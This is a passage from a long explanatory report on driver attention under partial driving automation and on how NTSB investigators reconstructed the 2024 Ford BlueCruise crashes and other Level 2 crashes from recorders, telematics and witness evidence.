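Cameras aimed at a driver's face measure attention more directly than a record of what the hands are doing. Gaspar and Carney (2019), in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, gave ten people a Tesla Model S for a week of commuting on a busy interstate and asked them to use Autopilot as much as they felt comfortable with. Overall, they spent 74% of their glance time on the road ahead and 13% on the instrument panel. With Autopilot on, single glances lasted longer, and so did the longest spells in which drivers looked away several times in quick succession.

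The averages don't show these long periods of looking away, which matter most for safety. A driver who looks at a screen twenty times for half a second each time looks away for the same total time as one who looks once for ten seconds, but only the second drives 1,000 feet at highway speed in one stretch without seeing the road.

In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) compared drivers' glances just before and just after 290 occasions when the driver chose to switch Autopilot off in a non-critical situation. The driver, road and traffic were nearly the same before and after. With Autopilot on, off-road glances were longer and more often directed at things unrelated to driving. Of the glances down or to the centre console, 22% lasted more than two seconds, in which a car at 70 mph travels about 205 feet. Drivers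 did not compensate by looking at the road for longer between these glances.

Drivers using Autopilot also made fewer of the off-road glances that help with driving. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) reports a similar result from a simulator, where people checked the speedometer less under automation than when driving manually. This makes sense because the car is controlling the speed, but a driver may then know less about her own situation even when she isn't looking at her phone.

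*Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement* compared the same 19 drivers with automation systems active and with the systems available but switched off. This avoids the bias that could arise if people who choose cars with automation are unusual drivers. The drivers looked away more and were more likely to browse on their phones when the systems were active. But drivers decide when to switch automation on, and they may do so because the road is quiet or because they want to use the phone. Some of the difference would then reflect their reasons for switching it on rather than an effect of the automation. This objection is weaker for the comparison by Morando and colleagues, but it still applies, since drivers may switch Autopilot off because the road ahead demands attention.

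These glance patterns also occur in real crashes. The NTSB found that before one of the 2024 Ford crashes, the driver repeatedly looked away from the road and looked back only briefly.

### Slow to act, even with eyes on the road

A driver who looks up in time still has to work out what is happening. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually controlled plants would arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they formed predictions and decisions about the plant that no instrument displays. An operator who suddenly has to take over from automation hasn't had that preparation and must act on minimal information. Bainbridge concluded that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should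 build the plant.

Canellas and Haga describe the driver's position with a thought experiment. You are half of a two-person team, and only your teammate has the instructions. Your teammate may stop at any time without notice, you will then have to finish the job immediately, and any failure will be entirely your fault.

A system that stops steering and hands back control gives the driver something to notice, but if it keeps driving towards a hazard, the driver has to notice the problem unaided. People are generally unsuited to this task, according to *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a simulator study of malfunctions.

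Drivers using automation may react late even when they are looking at the road. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people in a simulator encountered pedestrians and other hazards with and without automation. Under automation, they began to brake or steer significantly later and came closer to a collision. The researchers found only one difference in how soon drivers first looked at a pedestrian, and they suspected it was a fluke. Most people acted before they had to when driving manually, but under automation they seem to have seen the hazard and waited.

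Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, showed that this waiting can end in a crash. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers supervised a car with highly reliable automation. After they had followed another vehicle for 30 uneventful minutes, it changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag that they had to avoid. Some drivers had been explicitly told about the system's limits and their own responsibility, and reminders from the car kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking straight at the object.

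A later analysis of 76 drivers' responses in this kind of test found that only people with high trust in the automation crashed. Some never put their hands on the wheel, and requiring drivers to hold it did not change how they responded. Victor and colleagues concluded that a driver has to understand that action is needed, and that neither looking at the threat nor holding the wheel guarantees this. If they are right, a driver whom a camera correctly detects watching the road could still crash because she expects the car to brake.

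The 28% was measured on a test track, so it does not estimate what would happen on a highway. People on a test track know that somebody has arranged the drive, and some will assume that nobody would let them hit anything dangerous. A sensible driver might also choose to run over a garbage bag. But the drivers who reacted in time were on the same track as those who crashed, so the setting alone does not explain why the two groups differed in trust.

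Drivers may also wait because they no longer feel that they are driving. Psychologists call the feeling of causing one's own actions the "sense of agency", and it tends to weaken as automation increases. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) studied how the steering itself affects drivers' sense of control and responsibility. They put 24 people in a virtual-reality simulator, in a car that had to overtake slower traffic on a two-way country road. In every automated trial, the car silently failed to detect a motorcyclist and would hit the rider unless the driver steered away.

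In one mode, the driver and the automation both pushed on the steering wheel continuously. In the other, a firm push by the driver switched the automation's steering off until the driver let go. Drivers who fought the car's steering more felt that it understood them less. Drivers commented that resistance from the car reduced their sense of control, while gentle guidance in the direction they already wanted to go improved it. This suggests that a car can discourage its driver from intervening by pushing back, but the researchers didn't test whether a stronger sense of control makes people watch the road. The participants were all aged 23 to 36, came from one university's student and research community, and had been told that the automation might fail.

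### What owners think their cars can do

People may behave differently in cars they own and have used for months than in borrowed cars or simulators. For *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (2024), Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli surveyed 200 regular users of Super Cruise, 202 of Tesla's Autopilot and 202 of Nissan and Infiniti's ProPILOT Assist. All three groups said they were more likely to do other things while using the system than while driving unassisted.

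Drivers' trust varied greatly between systems. In the 2022 version of the survey, Mueller and colleagues reported that 53% of Super Cruise users felt comfortable letting the system drive without watching the road, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users. All three are Level 2 systems, which require drivers to keep watching the road.

A gap that large suggests that overreliance depends on the cars, how companies sell them or who buys them, and is not a fixed feature of human nature. The survey can't show which of these makes the difference. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* points out that most Super Cruise owners were over 50, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35. Both groups were mostly male, whereas ProPILOT Assist had roughly equal numbers of men and women. Drivers who feel comfortable looking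 away also may not do it, and people may not report their own habits honestly.

Mueller told IIHS that many of the drivers had already been forced to take over suddenly because the automation did something unexpected, sometimes while they were doing something they shouldn't have been. Such scares evidently don't always stop drivers from relying too much on the system, and a driver who recovers in time may even conclude that she always can.

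### Drivers who keep watching

Many drivers do keep watching. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 Tesla users about when they switch the system off. They said they did so in bad weather, on unusual roads, when the car steered erratically, and when they expected the system to fail. One driver in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* said they stopped using the system for about a month after the car braked from 80 mph to about 40 on a clear interstate for no reason.

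This is the kind of selective use carmakers hope for, but the sample is unusual. Nordhoff and De Winter recruited through online forums for Tesla enthusiasts, and 91% of the interviewees were men and 30% were engineers. In the same round of interviews, interviewees also described people who slept at the wheel or tricked the steering sensor. Some enthusiasts evidently use the system carefully and others recklessly, and perhaps the same person does both on different roads.

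Most of the interviewees also had FSD Beta, a more ambitious Tesla system for city streets, which then made frequent and visible mistakes. Nordhoff and De Winter's classification lists anticipating a failure as a reason drivers switched off FSD Beta, but not as a reason they switched off standard Autopilot. These drivers' vigilance is compatible with the theory of complacency, because they watched the system that often went wrong. We should not expect the same care from them once it improved.

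Measurements of mental workload are harder to reconcile with the theory. Reagan and colleagues discuss two studies by McDonnell and others (2023), who tested drivers on highways before and after about six weeks with a partly automated car. At first the drivers' workload was about the same with and without automation. After six weeks it was higher with automation, the opposite of what one would expect if they had stopped paying attention. On the simpler of two highways, though, their workload under automation had fallen since the first test. Perhaps experienced drivers keep supervising on demanding roads and relax on dull ones. The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* describes a study of this kind, with 30 drivers and five car models, that recorded brain activity as well as reactions. In such tests a researcher usually rides along or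 at least sets the route, which may keep drivers attentive.

### From glances to crashes

Most of the road studies followed between 10 and 29 drivers, far too few to measure crash rates. The analysed data for the 29 Volvo drivers covered about 8,600 miles. At the invented rates used earlier, 0.1 to 0.3 crashes per million miles, drivers would have to cover several million miles, on average, for each crash. Researchers therefore count glances and phone use instead.

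The substitution is reasonable for manual driving, where tasks that occupy the eyes and hands are known to raise the risk of a crash. It is less clearly reasonable for a car that holds its lane and distance by itself. Reagan and colleagues accept that, all else being equal, eating a sandwich should be safer in such a car, and that it is unclear whether drivers are safer overall with partial automation or without it. A driver who glances away may also still be attentive. To judge a driver's state, Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, adopt a theory in which a driver is attentive as long as she takes in enough information for her situation, whatever else she is doing. On an empty, straight road, that may require few glances.

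The experiments show that many drivers relax as the car takes over more of the work. But nobody can use the time drivers spend eating or looking at a phone to calculate how likely they are to miss a hazard that the car has also missed.

Drivers also tend to wait until they see no threat before looking away. This caution does little to protect them from a stopped vehicle on a quiet highway at night, because the road looks safe until seconds before they reach the vehicle.

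## How do investigators establish what the driver and the car each did?

After a crash in a partly automated car, investigators want to know whether the automation was on, whether the car detected the hazard, what alerts it gave, and what the driver was doing with her feet, hands and eyes. No single record covers all of this, so investigators combine several. The NTSB's report on the two fatal Ford BlueCruise crashes of 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, shows how they do this and how much can depend on luck. In both, a Ford in hands-free mode hit a vehicle stopped in a highway lane at night.

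| Evidence from the Fords | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag control module | Speed, pedals, steering and seat belt in the last 5 seconds | Where the driver was looking |
| Driver monitoring module | Gaze and alerts in the last 5 seconds, plus one photograph of the driver | Anything earlier |
| BlueCruise module | Automation status, what the sensors detected and images of the road, from 2 seconds before impact | Whether a warning the car requested reached the driver |
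| Data sent to Ford | Mode changes and alerts earlier in the trip | The impact itself |
| Phone company records | Times of calls and texts | Use of apps |
| Interviews | What people believed and remember | Reliable speeds and times |

### Recorders in the car

The airbag control module is the car's event data recorder, the closest equivalent to an aircraft's black box. Police in both cities downloaded its data themselves. The data showed that automatic emergency braking was switched on in both cars but that neither car requested it. Investigators need both entries because a car can fail to brake either because the driver has switched off emergency braking or because the car has detected nothing.

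Five seconds of data can show how a moving car behaved before an impact, but often not why another car had stopped in its path. The NTSB never found out why the Honda in San Antonio had stopped, and investigators could not download its module because the car, a 1999 model, was too old. One of the stopped cars in Philadelphia, a Toyota Prius, had a usable module, but it did not record the crash because the ignition was off.

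The BlueCruise module is the best evidence of what the car detected. In the Philadelphia crash, it showed that the combined camera and radar data first registered a stationary vehicle 49 feet ahead, 0.4 seconds before impact. The system's confidence in that detection was 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and emergency braking requires a 5. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but the module does not record whether the driver received it.

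In San Antonio the same module recorded nothing. Ford suggested that the car had suddenly lost electrical power, but police footage shows its hazard lights flashing afterwards, and the NTSB could not explain the failure. Investigators therefore know that the car did not brake, but not whether one of its sensors had detected the Honda with too little confidence for the system to act.

Neither car recorded whether the speed-limit function was on or what limit the car had detected, because Ford did not design any of its recorders to store this. The missing data matters because the NTSB later criticised how Ford had combined that function with BlueCruise.

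### When the software's verdict is wrong

The driver monitoring module records where the driver is looking and whether the software classes the driver as attentive, and the two can conflict. In San Antonio, the driver looked at the road for at most 0.4 of the last 5 seconds and spent most of the rest looking at the centre screen. The software still classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

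In Philadelphia, the module recorded the driver's gaze as on the road for all 5 seconds and classified her as attentive with high confidence. But its one photograph, taken 2 seconds before impact, shows her holding a dark object in front of her, and the NTSB concluded that she was probably using her phone. A carmaker could truthfully say that its system had recorded an attentive driver in both crashes, so investigators should ask for the gaze data and the image as well as the system's classification.

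Ford had to retrieve and decrypt the driver-monitoring data for the NTSB, using a tool that isn't for sale. Local police investigating an ordinary crash would need the same help from the company whose product they were investigating.

### Data sent to the manufacturer

Telematics is data that a car transmits wirelessly to its maker. Ford ran several telematics programmes, two of which are relevant to these crashes. One logs speed, automation status and other data once a second on the highways where hands-free driving works. It has no data for the last five and a half minutes before the San Antonio crash or for any of the Philadelphia trip.

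The other programme records changes in the driver monitoring system, such as a new alert. It recorded the San Antonio car alerting the driver to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. The module in the car covers only the last 5 seconds and contains no alerts, so an investigator with only the module might have concluded that the car never warned the driver. The driver told Ford that he recalled no alerts. In Philadelphia the programme recorded one alert, 26 seconds before impact.

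Ford collects this second kind of data from only a limited number of randomly selected cars. Both crashed cars happened to be among them.

### Phones, witnesses and light bulbs

Phone records may not show whether a driver was using a phone. The San Antonio driver's main phone showed no calls or texts in the three hours before the crash, but he had a second phone with an internet-based number. Google, which owned the number, had provided no data by the time the NTSB published its report, despite several subpoena requests. The Philadelphia driver's records show a five-second call nine minutes before the crash. Police could not download the phone itself, so nobody knows what was on its screen. The NTSB therefore wrote that phone use was "likely".

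Interviews can establish what a driver believed, which no recorder stores, but drivers are unreliable sources for measurements such as speed. The Philadelphia driver put her speed at no more than 64 mph, while the airbag module recorded 72.4 mph.

Investigators can sometimes check a witness's vague memory against how far drivers could see on the road. In San Antonio, a woman ahead of the Ford changed lanes to avoid the Honda, then saw the crash in her mirror somewhere between 5 and 15 seconds later. If the Ford had been right behind her, the Honda would have come into view suddenly when she changed lanes, and even an attentive driver might have had little time to react. But she had a clear view back for 1,200 feet, or nearly 12 seconds at 70 mph, and neither she nor the Ford's driver recalled seeing the other. The NTSB concluded that the Ford was not directly behind her.

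Neither of them remembered any lights on the Honda, but a laboratory examined a tail-light bulb and found a stretched filament. Filaments stretch this way when they are jolted while hot, so the brake light or parking light must have been on.

### The Katy crash

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver told investigators the car had been driving itself. According to court documents described in ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026), he said he last remembered being on Highway 6 in self-driving mode, and that he then "passed out".

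The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), was published on 15 July. Data from the car indicated that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more advanced Level 2 system, and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car hit the house at more than 70 mph, on a street with a 30 mph limit.

The driver was right that he had switched the system on, but the pedal data points to him as the cause of the crash. Investigators would have had reason to suspect the software if the record had shown only whether the automation was engaged. ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026) reports that Tesla's head of AI software had already posted in June that the driver floored the pedal and kept it pressed even after the crash.

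The Associated Press (2026) wrote that the finding suggested the software was not to blame, and Shepardson (2026), in *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*, wrote that it supported Tesla's argument. Both readings are reasonable, but the NTSB has not yet named a cause. In its July report, the agency said all aspects of the crash remained under investigation, and it had published no further findings by early December 2026.

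The largest unanswered question is why the driver would hold the accelerator down while heading for a house. According to the court documents, he neither braked nor tried to turn away. Doctors found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or street drugs. His search history included "Tesla FSD too timid", and Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash* dates such searches to the weeks before the crash. Impatience might explain pressing the pedal, but it hardly explains driving towards a wall at 73 mph. He may have mistaken the accelerator for the brake, or lost consciousness with his foot on the accelerator for a reason the tests missed.

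A pedal record cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it shows the pedal's position but not the driver's condition. A cabin image might, since an unconscious driver should look different from an impatient one, but the preliminary report mentions no such image. Avila's family is suing Tesla and the driver, and alleges that the car accelerated unintentionally. The court documents report no mechanical faults.

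The preliminary report also does not cover how the car responded, including whether the monitoring system issued an alert or whether emergency braking detected the house. Drivers need to be able to override the automation, for example to get out of a truck's way. Whether a car should accept full throttle on a 30 mph street that ends at a junction is a separate design question that the pedal data does not settle.

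### The crash-reporting order

Investigators examine very few crashes this closely. For the rest, the main American source of data is NHTSA's crash-reporting order, Standing General Order 2021-01. It covers Level 2 crashes that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow. Since June 2025, companies have had five days to report a crash after learning of it.

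Under that wording, a company has nothing to report if it does not learn of a crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff saw the driver's post on an online forum for Mach-E owners. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called about it. Ford never designed its telematics to detect crashes, so they do not transmit whether the airbags have deployed.

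The NTSB counted the crash reports from July 2021 to December 2025. Nine carmakers reported fewer than 10 crashes each, eight reported between 10 and 31, and two others reported 60 and 99. Tesla reported 2,439, about 85% of the total. Telematics was the source for 83% of Tesla's reports, and the NTSB's percentages imply that it was the source for roughly a quarter of all other companies' reports combined.

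The NTSB allowed that differences between the systems might explain some of the gap, but thought its size pointed to another cause, and concluded that the database probably misses many crashes. Reports depend on three things:

Reports = miles driven with the system on × crashes per mile × share of crashes the maker learns about

The database contains only the result. With invented numbers, two makers might compare like this:

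| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with the system on | 1,000 million | 200 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Actual crashes | 200 | 80 |
| Share the maker learns about | 90% | 10% |
| Reports | 180 | 8 |

Maker A files more than 22 times as many reports, although its system crashes half as often per mile. Ranking makers by raw counts would therefore penalize the company that does the most to detect its own crashes. Neither Tesla's total nor its good telematics shows whether its systems are worse than other companies' or just as good.

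Even a true crash rate would need adjusting for where people use each system, since crashes on city streets differ from those on highways. A report also does not mean that the automation caused the crash. The Katy crash met the reporting criteria because the system was on and somebody died, even though the driver had overridden the system. The reports are more useful as a list of crashes to investigate individually, as NHTSA did in its review of 956 Tesla crashes.

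### Stopped Teslas and redacted filings

Members of the public often cannot learn much from individual crash reports. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes from October 2025 that reporters matched to Tesla's filings. In Florida, a 2020 Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 at about 9:25 p.m., and a truck knocked it into a second truck. In Arizona, another 2020 Model 3 stopped on a freeway in Mesa just after 3 a.m., and a pickup hit it from behind. Both Tesla drivers died. The filings list the cars' speed as 0 mph and driver assistance as verified to be engaged.

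The records do not give the public a reason for the stops. Tesla redacted the narrative of each crash, the software version, and the field on whether the car was within its operating conditions as confidential business information. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further cases and raised the same problem of redacted records.

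The missing narrative could change the attribution. The software may have braked for something that was not there. The driver may have fallen ill or asleep, and the car may have stopped because he no longer responded, as some Level 2 systems are designed to do. Or the driver may have braked, or the car may have broken down. "Engaged at 0 mph" is compatible with several of these explanations, and an event recorder that keeps five seconds of data would not help if the car had been stopped for longer.

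The redactions hide these fields from the public but not from NHTSA, so the regulator can still look for a defect. Tesla may also have a commercial interest in keeping rivals from tracking its software version by version. That interest is a weaker reason to withhold a plain account of why a car stopped on a freeway, and the redactions prevent outside researchers from checking the regulator's work. There is a similar dispute in Europe, where the Dutch authority that approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026 sealed its safety review at Tesla's request.

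### What the rules require cars to record

American law does not require a car to have an event data recorder, although NHTSA estimates that 99.5% of 2021 models had one. A federal regulation, Part 563, sets standards for the recorders that carmakers choose to install. The regulation covers data such as speed and braking, but not driver assistance or automation. The NTSB was able to get data from Ford's monitoring and BlueCruise modules only because Ford had chosen to record it.

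The European Union is stricter. Its General Safety Regulation of 2019 has required an event data recorder in every new car since July 2024. The recorder must store, among other data, speed, braking and inputs from the car's active safety systems. Since 2018 the EU has also required cars to call the emergency services automatically after a serious crash. In the United States this feature is optional. Ford's version was off by default, and in San Antonio it made no call. In Philadelphia it did call, but the data it sent to Ford did not include whether BlueCruise was on. Making these calls compulsory would help ambulances arrive sooner, but manufacturers would still not learn from them that their automation had been involved.

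In March 2026 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA close both American gaps for new cars capable of Level 2 driving. The NTSB called for a telematics system that notifies the manufacturer of any crash that meets the reporting criteria. It also called for recorders that store whether the automation was available and engaged, whether the car blocked its activation, what alerts the driver received, and any faults in the automation, the monitoring system or the collision avoidance system.

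Automatic notification would raise privacy questions, since Ford's telematics currently depend on the owner's consent, which the owner can withdraw. It would also improve only one of the three terms in the formula above. NHTSA would have a far more complete list of crashes, but it still couldn't calculate a crash rate without the number of miles that each system drives.

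## What happened in the two Ford BlueCruise crashes of 2024?

The San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes happened eight days apart. Three people from the stopped vehicles died, and both Ford drivers had minor injuries. Neither the drivers nor their cars braked or steered away. In its March 2026 report, the NTSB listed the driver first among the causes of both crashes, but it assigned the car's design a different role in each.

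### San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving his Ford home to Houston on Interstate 10. He was following directions to a charging station on the large screen in the middle of the dashboard. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the centre lane ahead, and the Ford hit it at 74.7 mph, in a 70 mph zone. The Honda overturned and its driver died.

An attentive driver could have avoided this crash. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. A woman driving ahead of the Ford had seen the Honda and changed lanes. The Ford's driver was not new to the system either, since he had bought the car new and it had covered almost 12,000 miles.

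The driver monitoring system sampled his gaze five times a second. The table shows the last 5 seconds before the crash, with distances calculated from the car's speed.

| Looking at | For | Distance from the Honda at the start of the glance |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 seconds | 550 feet |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 395 feet |
| Screen | 1.6 seconds | 350 feet |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 175 feet |
| Screen | 1.0 second | 130 feet |
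| Road | 0.2 seconds | 20 feet |

He looked at the road for 1 second in total, and his longest single glance lasted 0.4 seconds. Another passage of the NTSB's report mistakenly says the total was no more than 0.4 seconds.

To stop in time, he probably had to brake when he first looked at the road. At that speed, a car braking as hard as the NTSB considers typical for this model needs about 350 feet to stop if the driver reacts in 1.5 seconds, and about 405 feet if he takes 2 seconds. Both reaction times come from a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens (2007), which the NTSB cites. Drivers took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond to a hazard if they had just looked inside the car for less than 1.1 seconds, and 2 seconds if they had looked for more than 1.6 seconds.

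He would also have had to recognise in 0.4 seconds that the Honda was not moving. Drivers can tell that a vehicle has stopped mainly by how quickly it grows in their view, and a short glance shows little of that growth. They also recognise hazards less readily when they don't expect them, and few people expect a stopped car on a nearly empty highway. In experiments by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), which the NTSB also cites, people who saw brief clips of driving missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of the clips contained one.

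The driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. The system's only photograph of him, taken 2 seconds before impact, shows one eye apparently closed and the other partly open. The gaze data indicate that he was looking at the screen at that moment, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue, although the photograph might suggest drowsiness.

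### Why the software classed him as attentive

Ford's software treats a driver as distracted after 5 continuous seconds of looking away from the road. Looking back for 0.2 seconds normally restarts the count. A driver could therefore look away for 4.9 seconds, look back for 0.2 seconds and repeat this for a whole trip without an alert, while watching the road only 4% of the time.

The San Antonio driver's last three glances at the screen were each well short of 5 seconds, and also under 2 seconds, the maximum that NHTSA's guidelines for in-car screens recommend for a single glance. The danger came from the pattern of repeated glances, which the software did not assess. The European rating programme Euro NCAP now requires systems to add up such glances.

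Each of the two earlier alerts, a chime and a message 29 and 8 seconds before impact, meant that the driver had been looking away for at least 5 seconds and possibly 8. The NTSB adds these periods to the final 4 seconds of looking away and concludes that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The 30-second window should be slightly longer, since the first period began at least 34 seconds before the crash.

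The later alert came when the Ford was about 880 feet from the Honda, more than twice the distance it needed to stop. The driver presumably looked up, which reset the timer, and then went back to the screen.

### Philadelphia

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford north on Interstate 95 through a work zone, where the speed limit was 45 mph instead of the usual 55. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Prius's driver was standing beside the Elantra and the Elantra's driver was getting out when the Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph, killing them both.

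The Ford's driver had been drinking. About three and a half hours after the crash, a hospital measured 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre in her blood serum. The NTSB divided this by 1.2 to convert it to a whole-blood level, then added back the alcohol her body would have eliminated since the crash, at 0.01 to 0.025 grams per decilitre an hour. It estimated that her level at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. A blood test also found cannabis but could not show when she had used it. Newsday reported that, as of 31 March 2026, she was awaiting trial on a charge of DUI homicide.

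She had last switched to hands-free mode only 86 seconds before impact, at 78 mph, so an hour of boredom cannot explain why she stopped watching. The car alerted her to look at the road 26 seconds before the crash, and 3 seconds later it recorded her eyes as back on it.

She also had less time to react than the driver in San Antonio. The road curved over a slight crest, so the Elantra came into view from about 524 feet away. Covering that distance took 5 seconds at her speed and would have taken nearly 8 at the speed limit. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of her may have hidden the Elantra for part of that time. The Genesis driver swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers further on. At 1.8 seconds before impact, the Ford's sensors were still tracking a vehicle, probably the Genesis, but the BlueCruise module's 2-second record is too short to show when the Genesis changed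 lanes.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver at 45 mph would probably have had time to notice the Elantra and at least begin to avoid it. At 72 mph, even an attentive driver might not have managed this. Speed may therefore have mattered as much as attention in Philadelphia, whereas in San Antonio an attentive driver would have had plenty of time to react even at 75 mph.

### The phone test

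In November 2024, investigators tested whether the Philadelphia driver could have been looking at a phone while the software recorded her as looking at the road. They seated a man in a parked Mach-E, matched his posture to the car's photograph of her and had him hold a 6-inch phone at the top of the steering wheel. Ford's engineers gave the investigators a live display of where the software recorded him as looking.

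| Where he looked | Where the software placed his gaze |
|---|---|
| At the phone, held upright | Windshield |
| At the phone, held sideways | Windshield |
| At the top of the steering wheel, without a phone | Instruments |
| Just below the windshield, six trials | Instruments in five; alternating with windshield in one |

The camera sits on top of the steering column and faces the driver, so it cannot see an object between the top of the wheel and the windshield. The software estimates the direction of the driver's gaze, and a phone held in that space is in roughly the same direction as the road.

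The test used only one volunteer, who was 3 inches taller than the driver. It shows that the software can mistake looking at a phone for looking at the road, but not that it did so that night. A drunk driver who stared ahead without taking anything in would have left the same gaze record. The NTSB therefore says only that the system's limitations "would have permitted" her to use a phone without an alert. It has less evidence for its suggestion that she held the phone there to avoid alerts. The earlier alert fits that explanation, but she may have wanted to keep the road in the corner of her eye.

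The monitoring system was not designed to detect drunkenness or drowsiness. Ford has a separate function that checks a driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, but it works only while the driver is steering, so switching on BlueCruise disables it.

### Why neither car braked

Ford designed the adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stopped vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, to avoid false alarms, and both cars were travelling faster than that. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), a summary of a defect investigation, gives the cut-off as 62 mph.

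Automatic emergency braking has no such cut-off for vehicles, but it brakes only when the combined radar and camera data indicate a hazard with high confidence. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, but signs and bridges also reflect it, so carmakers are reluctant to have a car brake hard for a stationary object on radar alone. Darkness makes it harder for the camera to confirm what the radar has detected. Higher speeds make detection and confirmation harder because the car has to identify the object from further away. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this kind to brake for a stationary vehicle in conditions like these.

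In Philadelphia, the system detected no vehicle ahead from 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, and at 0.4 seconds it assigned no confidence to its detection of the Elantra. The camera software never identified a threat, but a low-resolution image from the same camera, taken 1 second before impact, shows the Elantra and what looks like a person beside it.

A lower confidence threshold would have made little difference, because even full braking for 0.4 seconds takes less than 9 mph off a car's speed. Detecting the car a second earlier would have reduced the impact speed much more. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph, as in San Antonio, would hit a stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking hard 146 feet away, about 1.3 seconds before it would otherwise hit. Using injury data from Doecke and colleagues (2020), the NTSB put the chance of serious or fatal injury at 76%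 for an impact at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

A buyer could not have learned about this limitation from safety ratings. The Mach-E did well in emergency braking tests with a stopped car, but the top test speed was 25 mph in the United States and about 50 mph in Europe. According to the owner's manual, the system worked up to the car's maximum speed, though less well at night.

NHTSA identified two more crashes in which BlueCruise-equipped Mach-Es hit stationary objects or stopped or slow vehicles. It also found a pattern of complaints from owners whose cruise control had unexpectedly failed to slow for a vehicle ahead, often leaving them to brake hard. In many of those cases, an attentive driver made up for the car's failure. NHTSA's investigation covers both the limits of the sensors and drivers' ability to respond when the car reaches those limits. It was one of three BlueCruise investigations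 the agency had pending in March 2026, according to Shepardson.

### The probable causes

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | The driver did not respond to the stopped car because he was distracted, probably by the navigation screen. This stemmed from overreliance on the automation and disengagement from driving. | The driver did not respond to the stopped cars because of alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. The distraction stemmed from overreliance on the automation and misuse of it. |
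| Contributing factor: the car | The automation, including emergency braking, could not detect and respond to the stopped car. | Ford did not adequately integrate speed assistance with BlueCruise, which allowed excessive speed. |
| Contributing factor: people | The Honda was stopped in a traffic lane, possibly because its driver was impaired. | The driver was going about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. |

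The NTSB named the failure to detect a stopped vehicle as a factor in the San Antonio crash, although the BlueCruise module there recorded no data. It did not name that failure as a factor in Philadelphia, where the recorded data show it in detail. Speed is the most likely reason for the difference. The NTSB found that at 45 mph, the Philadelphia car's collision warning and emergency braking would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe. The San Antonio car was only about 5 mph over the limit, so obeying the limit would have changed little.

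BlueCruise does not require drivers to use Ford's speed assistance, which they can set to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. The NTSB inferred that speed assistance was off in the Philadelphia crash because the car was going 72 mph, more than 20 mph over the work-zone limit of 45. This assumes that the camera had read the work-zone signs. The car's map still listed the limit as 55 mph, and 72 is within 20 mph of that. No record shows whether speed assistance was on, so the inference is reasonable but not certain.

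Compulsory speed assistance would have needed a much smaller allowance above the speed limit to be useful, because at the system's most permissive setting the car could still have approached the Elantra at 65 mph.

The NTSB did not list the monitoring system among the probable causes or contributing factors of either crash. Much of its criticism of Ford is in its separate findings, where it concluded that Ford's resetting timer "does not effectively mitigate" distraction.

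### Who could have prevented the crashes

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| The Ford's driver | Kept returning to the screen, despite two alerts | Drove after drinking, sped and probably used a phone |
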